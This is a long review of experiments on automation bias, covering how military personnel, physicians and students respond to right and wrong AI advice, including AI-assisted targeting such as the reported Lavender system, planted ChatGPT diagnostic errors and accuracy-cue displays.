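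The test should give each person far more wrong advice, while keeping most of the advice right, as a useful system would. With 40 rounds and an aid that is right three-quarters of the time, each cadet would receive ten wrong recommendations. If cadets' first answers were as accurate as in the 2025 practice rounds, two groups of about 265 would each provide roughly 2,000 chances to follow wrong advice that contradicted a first answer, compared with about 200 in the whole 2025 cadet sample. Assigning whole sections to groups would make these answers less informative than the same number from individually assigned cadets, and using three groups would leave fewer cadets in each, but the trial could still detect much smaller effects.

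Researchers would then report separately how often each group followed right and wrong advice that contradicted their first answers, to show whether cadets had become better at telling right advice from wrong or only more suspicious of advice in general. Some rounds should have a human adviser, to show whether any new caution was specific to AI. Others should show the AI's label before the cadet answers, as a real display often would. In a separate monitoring task, the aid should sometimes fail to flag a hostile aircraft, so that the study also measures omission errors. A second test six months later, with a different aid, would show whether the cadets had learned a lasting skill or only the faults of one machine.

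## Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system. They had to say whether they would approve a strike, whereas the West Point cadets only had to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants were less willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from the AI than when it came from people.

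This is surprising because press reports had described Israeli personnel in Gaza approving AI-generated targets in as little as 20 seconds. But the experiments and the reports could both be accurate, since they measured different things.

### The two experiments

The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system that a military had used for targeting. Participants assessed intelligence about a possible target from either the AI or human analysts and decided whether to approve a strike. Some strikes were likely to harm many more civilians than others. Before they had results, the researchers wrote in a University of Haifa project outline, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, that soldiers might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient. They also wrote that soldiers might prefer human analysts because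 AI has limitations and nobody is clearly accountable for its errors.

According to Shereshevsky's summary in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants approved strikes more readily when the advice came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the targeting system, especially when many civilians were likely to be harmed. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

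Men, political conservatives and participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, according to a reader's comment that draws on the paper's tables. The comment appears on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post that reprints the paper's abstract.

This is better evidence of distrust of algorithms than the results for US national security professionals or West Point cadets, who treated advice from people and algorithms similarly.

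Participants may have trusted the AI just as much when more civilians were at risk. Suppose an officer believes that human analysts identify targets correctly 90% of the time and the AI 85% of the time. The officer might want to be 70% sure of the target before approving a strike that would harm few civilians, so either source would be enough. If the strike would harm many, the officer might want to be 88% sure and would approve it only on the word of the human analysts. The officer's view of the AI is the same in both cases, but the small difference in perceived accuracy affects the decision only when many civilians would be harmed.

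### What an approval rate leaves out

An experiment can show whether soldiers trust AI advice as much as they should only if researchers know which strikes should have gone ahead. That is hard to establish even when everyone agrees on who the target is, because the law forbids civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage, and Shereshevsky notes that this rule leaves broad discretion.

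An approval rate can leave out a lot of information. Suppose officers review 100 strikes proposed by human analysts and 100 proposed by an AI, and each source has mistaken a civilian for a fighter in 20 of its proposals.

| Source and response | Correct targets approved (of 80) | Mistaken targets approved (of 20) | All approvals (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human analysts | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| AI: officers are warier of every target | 64 | 16 | 80 |
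| AI: officers catch over half of the mistakes | 71 | 9 | 80 |
| AI: officers reject only correct targets | 60 | 20 | 80 |

All three responses to the AI would count as the same ten-point aversion. In the last row, the officers approve every mistaken target.

The second row shows how soldiers can be averse to AI and still approve its advice too readily. These officers approve fewer targets from the AI than from human analysts, but they still approve 16 of the AI's 20 mistakes. Even if an experiment comparing AI with human analysts shows that soldiers do not defer more to AI than to people, they may still defer too much to both.

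The two errors also have different consequences. As Shereshevsky explains, the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, so refusing a lawful strike usually loses some military advantage, while approving a mistaken one can kill civilians. This is a good reason to be cautious about recommendations from both the AI and human analysts. If the analysts make more mistakes than the AI, officers who trust them more are being too lenient with the less reliable source.

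### Showing the sources

According to the same reader's comment, the strike scenarios in the second experiment came with three points of source data. The preference for human analysts shrank, and the researchers write that such "explainable AI" features promote more thoughtful evaluations of the system's recommendations.

The smaller gap alone does not show better judgement. Soldiers who see the sources may notice weak evidence and reject bad targets, or they may find the recommendation more convincing whether or not it is right. The tutors tested by Chen and colleagues seemed to show mainly the second effect. On the cases GPT-4 got wrong, they made more errors when they saw its written reasons as well as its label.

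If everyone in the second experiment saw the source data and nobody in the first did, participants were not randomly assigned to see it. Differences in the participants or timing of the two experiments could then explain some of the change.

Another commenter on Schneier's post points out that an analyst who sees some of the inputs cannot tell whether the system has left others out. Three consistent pieces of evidence are less reassuring if the software selected them from a file that also contained contrary evidence. A useful test would count how many soldiers reject recommendations based on weak or contradictory sources.

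### The Lavender reports and the dispute over them

In the first week of April 2024, +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call reported, based on interviews with intelligence officers, that an Israeli system called Lavender identified Palestinians with possible links to Hamas and other armed groups as potential targets (Sharma, 2024, *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas*). According to a passage from *Black Box Warfare* quoted under Schneier's post, Lavender reportedly picked out more than 37,000 targets early in the war, and many operators came to trust it so much that they sometimes took only 20 seconds to approve one.

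The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute this picture. In a statement carried by the NZ Herald, the IDF said its tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". An intelligence official added that an officer must sign off on any recommendation from the IDF's "big data processing" systems. According to *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, the IDF describes the system as an intelligence management tool that only finds correlations in data. RUSI points out that even such a tool could reasonably count as a decision-support system, and that analysts would still need to understand how it works.

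RUSI's earlier article *Israel's Targeting AI* expressed doubt that the IDF was using AI as sophisticated and autonomous as some reports claimed. But it was about a different system, Habsora (also called the Gospel), so it does not directly rebut the reports about Lavender.

The IDF's statement that an officer signs off on every target and the reports that officers spend 20 seconds on each could both be true. A signature shows that someone took responsibility for a decision, but it shows little about how carefully they checked it.

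Even if the 20-second figure is right, automation bias may not be the main cause. RUSI suggests a mix of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* puts more emphasis on decisions by senior officials. Its sources say these officials loosened the criteria for choosing which people to kill in their homes and raised the number of civilian deaths permitted in each strike. An operator who approved a target under those rules might have been following orders correctly, in which case training in how AI fails would have changed little.

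In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) goes further and argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. On this account, the human check served partly to justify the strikes.

### Decisions in a survey and in a war

The number of targets alone could explain much of the haste. Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, which 20 reviewers working eight-hour days could finish in less than two days. At ten minutes each, they would need more than five weeks. An army that wants to strike quickly must hire many more reviewers, leave most of the targets alone or accept very short checks. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised a similar concern about AI targeting at a hearing in Washington in September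 2026.

Participants in a survey experiment do not have to get through thousands of targets. They also know that researchers will look at their answers, and one of Schneier's readers wonders whether this made them more careful. It might have, since being accountable for accuracy reduced errors among students in the cockpit experiments. The Israeli participants may also have heard about Lavender, because the controversy over AI targeting in Gaza was public before the experiments began. The researchers' project outline mentioned reports about it. Some participants may have wanted to show that soldiers do not approve a machine's recommendations without checking them.

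In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people ease their guilt over a decision by sharing responsibility for it with a machine. Survey participants have little guilt to ease because their decisions kill no one. An operator who approves real strikes every day may have much more reason to share responsibility with the system.

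Repetition probably also matters. According to the reports, operators' trust in Lavender grew, which suggests they learned to rely on it through use. Automation researchers have described a gradual decline in checking, and this could happen even faster in targeting because an operator who approves a mistaken target may never find out. A survey with only a few scenarios cannot show whether it does.

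These differences mostly suggest that the experiments underestimate how much soldiers defer to AI in war, but nobody has measured by how much. Researchers could use the replica system to find out by giving soldiers several hundred targets, including some known mistakes, and randomly assigning them either 20 seconds or ten minutes per target. This would show whether aversion persists under time pressure and whether soldiers miss more mistakes towards the end.

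Better judgement would not solve every problem that faster targeting creates. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If 10% of the targets proposed by each were mistaken and reviewers caught nine in ten of those mistakes, they would miss one mistaken target a year in the human-led process and about 180 with the AI system.

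Shereshevsky is more worried about lawful strikes. Armies have often attacked fewer targets than the law allowed, partly because they could not find or strike them all. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that AI removes this limit, so destruction could increase greatly even if every operator followed the law. Among other things, they propose presuming that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians. Shereshevsky acknowledges that this argument is theoretical, and it is unclear whether armies without AI would destroy much less.

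### Australian cadets and labelled video

The task in the Australian study by Dobos and colleagues did have right answers. The researchers tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, most of them in their third year. Each cadet played a gunner protecting colleagues with a remote-controlled weapon. In each of 12 video clips, about 20 seconds long, a stranger approached or walked past a friendly soldier, and the cadet could click a mouse to shoot. The cadets' orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

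In the first series of clips the stranger carried a rifle or a camera, and in the second a gun or a phone. The right decision was to shoot if the stranger was a genuine threat and hold fire otherwise. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels that imitated object-recognition software, and others had no labels.

The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often cadets decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets relied on what they could see for themselves. The researchers had also warned every cadet that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. The experiment cannot show what effect the warning had, because there was no unwarned group for comparison.

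Ignoring the labels was also sensible, because the experiment included as many incorrect labels as correct ones. As in the aircraft experiments, participants could benefit from the advice only if they could tell when it was right.

But the cadets' own visual judgments were not always reliable. If the published coefficients come from an ordinary logistic regression, they imply the following rates of correct decisions, averaged over the other features of the clips.

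| Clips | Stranger with a weapon | Stranger with a camera or phone |
|---|---|---|
| First series, higher resolution | 93% | 29% |
| First series, lower resolution | 82% | 14% |
| Second series, higher resolution | 96% | 94% |
| Second series, lower resolution | 98% | 87% |

On these figures, cadets shot most of the people holding a camera. A correct label could have prevented many of these mistakes, so the clips with cameras are the best place to look for harm from ignoring good advice. Dobos and colleagues estimate the effect of the labels across armed and unarmed strangers together, which could hide a benefit in those clips.

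The study was also too small to rule out a useful effect. The 81 cadets made at most 972 decisions, which the researchers split among four models. In the higher-resolution clips of the first series, the estimated difference in accuracy between correct and incorrect labels is close to zero, but the margin of error is wide. For a clip that cadets would otherwise get right half the time, it runs from a drop of about 14 percentage points with correct labels to a rise of about 21. The finding is better described as no detectable effect than as evidence that soldiers ignore AI.

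Dobos and colleagues leave open the possibility that such tools would make a difference in battle, and they call for tests in more complex and stressful simulations, where the right decision is less obvious.

### Senior American officers

In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Paul Lushenko describes surveying senior US officers at the Army War College in Pennsylvania and the Naval War College in Rhode Island, whose students include the military's future generals and admirals. He studied what shapes their trust in AI that works alongside people, where trust means believing that a new capability will perform as expected. Lushenko disputes the assumption that service members trust such systems automatically.

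Lushenko also warns that officers who distrust a targeting system may take longer to approve its recommendations, and that the delay could affect the outcome of a war. Critics of Lavender worry about approvals that are too fast. Both concerns are reasonable, because the right amount of time depends on how often the system is wrong and whether a longer check would reveal its mistakes.

The survey is weaker evidence about behaviour than the other two studies because it measured attitudes, and the US Army aviators' attitudes did not predict how much they used automation. The senior officers surveyed may also have more influence on which systems the military buys and what rules it sets than on individual targets, which more junior personnel often review.

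None of these studies found that military personnel automatically defer to AI, but their reasons for not deferring could be quite different. The Australian cadets could look at the stranger and decide for themselves, while the Israeli participants had to judge a target from intelligence they had not gathered themselves and had less opportunity to check independently. The Israeli participants' preference for human analysts is therefore more informative about trust in AI, and their task is closer to the work of the analysts who reportedly reviewed Lavender's targets.

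The airline pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire alert had long experience of reliable automation, whereas the Australian cadets were using unfamiliar labels that they knew might be wrong. Military personnel who are sceptical of a new system may therefore become less sceptical after months of accurate recommendations. An army that tests them only when the system arrives would not notice this change.

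## Physicians trained in AI literacy and given wrong answers

The West Point cadets had learned about AI in several courses, and nobody recorded how much of that teaching dealt with wrong answers. In three randomised trials in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested physicians who had all trained specifically in using LLM chatbots. These physicians scored far higher with ChatGPT than without it, but clearly lower when some of its advice was wrong.

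### What the physicians had learned

The training in the first two trials lasted 20 hours. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), which reports the second trial, the training covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Physicians also learned how to recognise AI errors, according to the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), where Qazi works. The second trial's registration, LUMS's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, also required hands-on practice in prompting and evaluation.

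This training is much more than an on-screen warning. But none of these descriptions includes the method that worked in the Berlin laboratory, where trainees relied on an aid, saw it fail and were then told what they had missed.

Shorter courses have similar aims. *Beyond the Black Box*, a 30-minute workshop, teaches hospital residents to check an AI answer against outside sources and the patient's circumstances, and to check more carefully when the clinical risk is higher. Focusing on high-risk tasks is a sensible use of limited attention, but residents can't tell from a task's risk which answers are wrong.

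### The first trial: access to ChatGPT

In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025), 58 physicians had 75 minutes to work through up to six vignettes (short written descriptions of a patient). The researchers randomly assigned some to use GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, along with conventional resources, and the others to use conventional resources alone.

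Physicians with the LLM scored 71.4% on average and those without it scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case. The LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it.

LUMS reports that physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, so copying its answers every time would not have been the best strategy. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seems to have missed. A physician who knew when to overrule the AI could therefore have done better than both the AI and the physicians in the study.

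Some of the 11.5 points may also reflect how physicians questioned the chatbot, rather than good advice they rejected. In the second trial, physicians received ready-made recommendations, and those whose recommendations contained no planted errors scored 84.9%. That is close to the roughly 83% the LLM scored alone in the first trial, though the cases may have differed in difficulty.

LUMS concludes that training in critical evaluation is essential. An earlier American trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, seems to support this, because access to a chatbot did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. But the American physicians also had less to gain, since the LLM alone outscored physicians with conventional resources by 16 points there and by about 39 in the Pakistani trial. The American results were also similar regardless of how much experience physicians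 had with the chatbot.

### The second trial: three wrong answers out of six

The second trial, later published in *NEJM AI*, ran in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians. Each diagnosed six vignettes and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to the registration, these errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them.

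In *Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, their top diagnosis and sensible next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing which group each physician belonged to.

| Average over all six cases | No planted errors | Errors in three cases | Difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
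| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis score | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because both groups received the same good advice on the other three cases. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, and the adjusted gap there would be twice as large, at 28 points for diagnostic reasoning and about 37 for the top diagnosis.

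The trial's abstract does not report the flawed cases separately, so the doubling rests on that assumption, which could be wrong in either direction. Physicians who noticed an error might have become suspicious of good recommendations too, or run out of time checking them. If their scores on the three sound cases fell by 5 points, for example, the gap on the flawed cases would be 23 points instead of 28.

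Each group of 22 physicians was given 132 cases in total, and a reasonable but imperfect diagnosis earned half a mark. The top diagnosis scores correspond to about 119.5 marks in the group without planted errors and 100.5 in the group with them. The errors therefore lowered the total by the equivalent of 19 correct diagnoses, or 29% of the 66 flawed cases.

According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If they read the same share of the flawed recommendations, the 19 lost diagnoses came from about 46 cases, or roughly two in every five.

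Scores also varied more in the group with planted errors, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points compared with 19.7 in the other group. If both groups' scores varied equally on the cases without errors, the scores on the cases with errors would have had a standard deviation of about 35. This suggests that some physicians did well despite the error while others lost most of the marks.

### What the second trial left out

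In the second trial, wrong advice still misled physicians who had received 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. The trained physicians lost 28 points on the flawed cases. If untrained physicians would have lost 40, training prevented nearly a third of the loss. If they would have lost 28, it made no difference, and if they would have lost only 20, it made the loss larger.

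The study also had no group without AI advice, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is automation bias. Physicians in the comparison group had the right answer on screen. Suppose physicians would diagnose 60% of the flawed cases correctly on their own and 90% with good advice. Those who received wrong advice and ignored it completely would still score 30 points lower than those who received good advice, because they had no help.

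This trial is also a poor guide to the average effect of using ChatGPT, because half of its cases contained planted errors. If ChatGPT made comparable errors in one case in 20, a loss of 28 points on each of those cases would lower the average score by only 1.4 points, far less than the gain from access in the first trial. However, physicians might be less alert to rarer errors, and an average score doesn't give fatal mistakes extra weight.

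### Would a colleague's mistake do the same harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how physicians reach diagnoses, object that wrong information harms reasoning regardless of its source. If they are right, the trial's results may reflect a general weakness in how physicians handle advice and have little to do with automation. The trial cannot settle this, because no physician received the same errors from a human colleague.

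In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each case came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the eight. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labeled it at random as coming from either an AI or an experienced radiologist.

Wrong advice made both groups much less accurate, and the label made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but this did not affect their diagnoses. The evidence supports the objection well for physicians reading X-rays.

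*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up study that gave only correct advice, found that physicians were more accurate when they believed the advice came from AI. The same readiness to follow AI could do more harm when the advice is wrong, but the study did not test this.

The harsh-grading experiment that Dolan described did test it, with 1,339 Greek teachers. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each teacher a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was three points too low or too high. When it was too low, the teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.39 points if the suggestion supposedly came from a colleague and 1.59 if it supposedly came from AI. The difference was 0.30 points (22%) in the researchers' regression and 0.20 points (14%)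 in the simple averages. When the suggested mark was too high, its supposed source made no significant difference.

An AI label can make wrong advice more persuasive, but people also make large errors without the label. The teachers who deferred most to AI were younger, highly educated and confident with technology, which suggests that familiarity with AI may not protect people from wrong advice.

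The trial's results are concerning even if the objection is right, because physicians who trust colleagues too much can also rely on ChatGPT more than its accuracy warrants. The objection matters more for deciding what to teach. If physicians are vulnerable to any plausible suggestion, a course on how LLMs work addresses only part of the problem. Practice in testing a suggested diagnosis against the patient's symptoms might help with wrong advice from both chatbots and colleagues.

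### Experienced radiologists and pathologists

Experience reading images seems to offer some protection against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

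| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate. A hospital that monitored radiologists only while its AI was working well could therefore wrongly conclude that inexperienced radiologists using AI were as safe as experienced ones. Even the most experienced group's accuracy was 37 points lower when the suggestion was wrong, though some of that drop may again come from not having a correct suggestion to help them.

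The X-ray experiment had similar results. Gaube and colleagues call physicians "susceptible" if they gave a wrong diagnosis every time they received inaccurate advice. 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians were susceptible, while another 28% of radiologists and 17% of the others got every such case right. Since each person saw only two cases with inaccurate advice, these figures imply that radiologists got about 50% of those cases wrong and the others about 62%.

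Those labels are weak evidence about individual radiologists. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of an error on each case, 25% would get both cases wrong and 25% would get both right by chance. The actual results were close to this, so a hospital could not use such a short test to identify the physicians who most need training.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct assessment. This rate is much lower than the mammogram results partly because it includes only correct assessments that were abandoned, whereas the mammogram figures include every wrong answer given after a wrong suggestion.

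In their final estimates, the pathologists gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own first estimate. More experienced pathologists, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less. Time pressure made the errors caused by automation bias larger but did not make the bias more frequent.

Relying less on AI is an improvement only if people still accept its good advice. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.0 points among students and 13.4 among all readers, while wrong feedback lowered it by 9.6 points among students and 4.8 among all readers. The more experienced readers seem to have gained as much from good advice and lost less from bad, which is consistent with their being better at telling the two apart.

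By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that endoscopists examining the esophagus for early signs of cancer disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were less likely than non-experts to correct a mistake after a right suggestion, and more likely to abandon a right answer that the AI had just confirmed. Abandoning a confirmed answer is hard to explain as stubbornness and may reflect uncertainty about the images.

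*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, also found that experts and more self-confident users were less susceptible to wrong AI advice, although only a few studies had examined this. These studies could not randomly assign years of experience, but they suggest that skill in the task gives physicians an independent reason to think a particular answer is wrong, which a general course on AI does not.

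### Learning from cases

Medical schools can teach students about AI early in their training. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise with 185 second-year medical students. After a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, the students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Students who were least accurate before using the chatbot benefited most, partly because they had the most room to improve.

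Students whose answers improved and students whose answers worsened both rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy did not change. Hayden and colleagues take this as a sign that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. But the students rated only how much the AI had influenced them, and a student whose answers it had made worse could truthfully say "a lot". Asking how confident they were in each change would have been a better test. Every student attended the lecture, so the exercise cannot show whether the lecture prevented any mistakes.

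Hayden and colleagues recommend following such exercises with a teacher-led discussion. An experiment with practising physicians suggests why seeing results alone may not be enough. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had classified as highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The classification was meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately.

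The physicians still gave the drug to 89% of the supposedly sensitive patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

The physicians' treatment choices had made the AI's classification appear correct. Because they treated more of the patients labelled sensitive, about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the others. To discover the error, they had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, but they had left only about three of the 30 "sensitive" patients untreated. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among internet users without describing the classification as AI-based. That result also fits the objection by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu.

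Feedback in training therefore works best when it covers the choice a person did not make. A teacher can do this in a diagnosis exercise by revealing the right answer, but a physician who follows a wrong recommendation in a clinic may never see what the alternative would have done.

### The third trial: accuracy cues

The third trial tested a change to the display instead of more teaching. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the vignettes contained deliberate errors, the same proportion as in the flawed arm of the second trial.

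The researchers randomly assigned some physicians to see two additional cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. The second was an accuracy rating for the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a red, orange or green light. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

If the cues made no difference on the three sound cases, they raised scores on the flawed ones by about 15 points. That would be roughly half of the estimated 28-point loss in the second trial, though the two trials used different models and participants. The interval also includes a very small benefit. The overall gain shows that the cues raised scores on the flawed cases by more than any extra suspicion of good advice lowered them on the sound ones, at least when half of the advice was wrong.

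The trial also shows that the physicians could still improve after their training. It can't show whether untrained physicians would have benefited as much, or which of the two cues caused the improvement.

The general accuracy figure seems the weaker of the two, because it is the same for every case and doesn't show which recommendations to doubt. But its wording may matter. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports a classification experiment with an AI that was right 80% of the time. On the samples that the AI got wrong, participants made errors 29% of the time if they had no information about its accuracy, 20% if they had read that it was "80% correct", and 13% if they had read that it was "20% wrong". The warning did not measurably reduce accuracy when the AI was right, but those samples were so easy that almost nobody got them wrong anyway.

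### If the models share an error

According to Lahore University of Management Sciences' trial registration, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average sets the traffic light's color. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

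The next table shows how this would work if ChatGPT's test accuracy were 85%, with invented ratings.

| Recommendation | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.1 | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and all three are certain | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Green |
| Right, with slight doubts | 95 | 90 | 95 | 93 | Orange |
| Wrong, and one model notices | 40 | 95 | 90 | 75 | Red |
| Wrong, and no model notices | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | Orange |

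A low rating from one model can be enough to turn the light red. If the other two ratings are 95, the low one has to be below 65. But if all three models miss the same error, the light looks the same as it does for ordinary good advice, or even turns green.

The three models' ratings are not fully independent of the advice, because GPT-5.1 is rating advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This probably mattered little in the trial, where the researchers planted the errors. A model that would have given the right diagnosis is likely to detect a wrong one put in its place. But when GPT-5.1 produces an error itself, it may rate that error highly for the same reason it produced it. The trial may therefore overstate how well the light would work on the errors ChatGPT makes in practice.

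LLMs from different companies also share weaknesses. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a test by Omar and colleagues in which six LLMs read 300 patient vignettes, each containing one false detail. The models elaborated on the false detail in an average of 66% of outputs, ranging from 50% to 82% depending on the model and prompt. Better prompts reduced the average to 44%.

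Suppose each of three models misses an error 66% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 29% of the time, but if they always fail together, the figure is 66%. Rating a finished recommendation is a different task from reading a patient's file, so the real rates could be much lower. The calculation only shows how much the benefit of adding a second and third model depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

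The light can also fail to turn red when it should, and physicians who rely on it could then make omission errors, as students did with cockpit aids. A trial could measure this by including errors that all three models miss and comparing physicians who see a reassuring light with physicians who see no light. If the first group did worse on those cases, a hospital would have to weigh that harm against the errors that the red lights caught.

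## Teaching students and the public to doubt chatbot answers

The trials in Pakistan could not measure the effect of 20 hours of AI training, because every physician had taken it. Experiments with school pupils, university students and other members of the public come closer to measuring what training does, because most compare people who had a lesson or a warning with people who had neither. The lessons and warnings are also far shorter, ranging from a single sentence to a two-hour workshop.

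### A text about ChatGPT's limits

A simple way to teach people to doubt chatbot answers is to give them something to read. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tried this with 36 students in their last year at Estonian secondary schools. They randomly assigned 19 students to read a text that explained how ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, what mistakes it makes and how to use it sensibly, with screenshots of real errors. The other 17 read only a general introduction to ChatGPT. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the full text and 0.9 minutes on the introduction.

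Everyone then worked through eight maths puzzles from a competition for pupils four or five years younger. Each puzzle came with a real ChatGPT answer, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Students decided whether to use the answer and, if not, chose from four alternatives.

| | Full text (19 students) | Introduction only (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers adopted | 48.7% (37 of 76) | 55.9% (38 of 68) |
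| Right answers ignored | 36.8% (28 of 76) | 19.1% (13 of 68) |

Across both groups, students adopted 52.1% of the wrong answers. The full text did not significantly reduce this share, but it significantly increased the share of right answers that students ignored.

Puppart and Aru find this hard to explain, because a general aversion to ChatGPT should have made students reject more wrong answers too. But it may have done so, since students who read the full text adopted 7 percentage points fewer wrong answers. With groups this small, the true effect could be anything from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise. The 18-point fall in the use of right answers is not reliably larger than the 7-point fall for wrong ones. The simplest explanation is that the text made students warier of every answer.

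There is no sign that the full text improved discrimination. The rates in the table give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.4 for students who read the full text and 0.7 for the others, with a response bias (c) of about −0.15 and −0.5. These figures are rough because the students saw ChatGPT's answer before giving their own. The researchers also excluded five students who spent less than 30 seconds on the full text, and they report no similar rule for the introduction. This may have left the full-text group more careful on average, which should have made the text look more effective than it was.

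Doubting an answer also helped students little when they could not solve the puzzle themselves. They rejected a wrong answer 69 times but then chose the right one only 22 times. Guessing at random among the other four options would have produced about 17 right answers.

Students who took longer to decide about wrong answers adopted fewer of them, which Puppart and Aru link to slower, more analytical thinking. But students who took longer over right answers ignored more of those, so a lesson that only slowed students down might not have helped.

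Other short texts have done better. According to Puppart and Aru, an experiment by Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. The results may differ because that study tested university students, or because, as Puppart and Aru suggest, people may trust LLMs differently from the simulated AI systems in earlier experiments. Puppart and Aru tested only 36 students, so chance may also partly explain their poorer result.

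### Warnings that lower trust

People can trust AI less and still believe what it has written. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) showed this in two experiments with 1,223 American adults, reported in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. Participants read a misleading article that the researchers had produced with ChatGPT. It argued for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. Participants then rated how far they agreed with related claims and how much they trusted AI-generated information.

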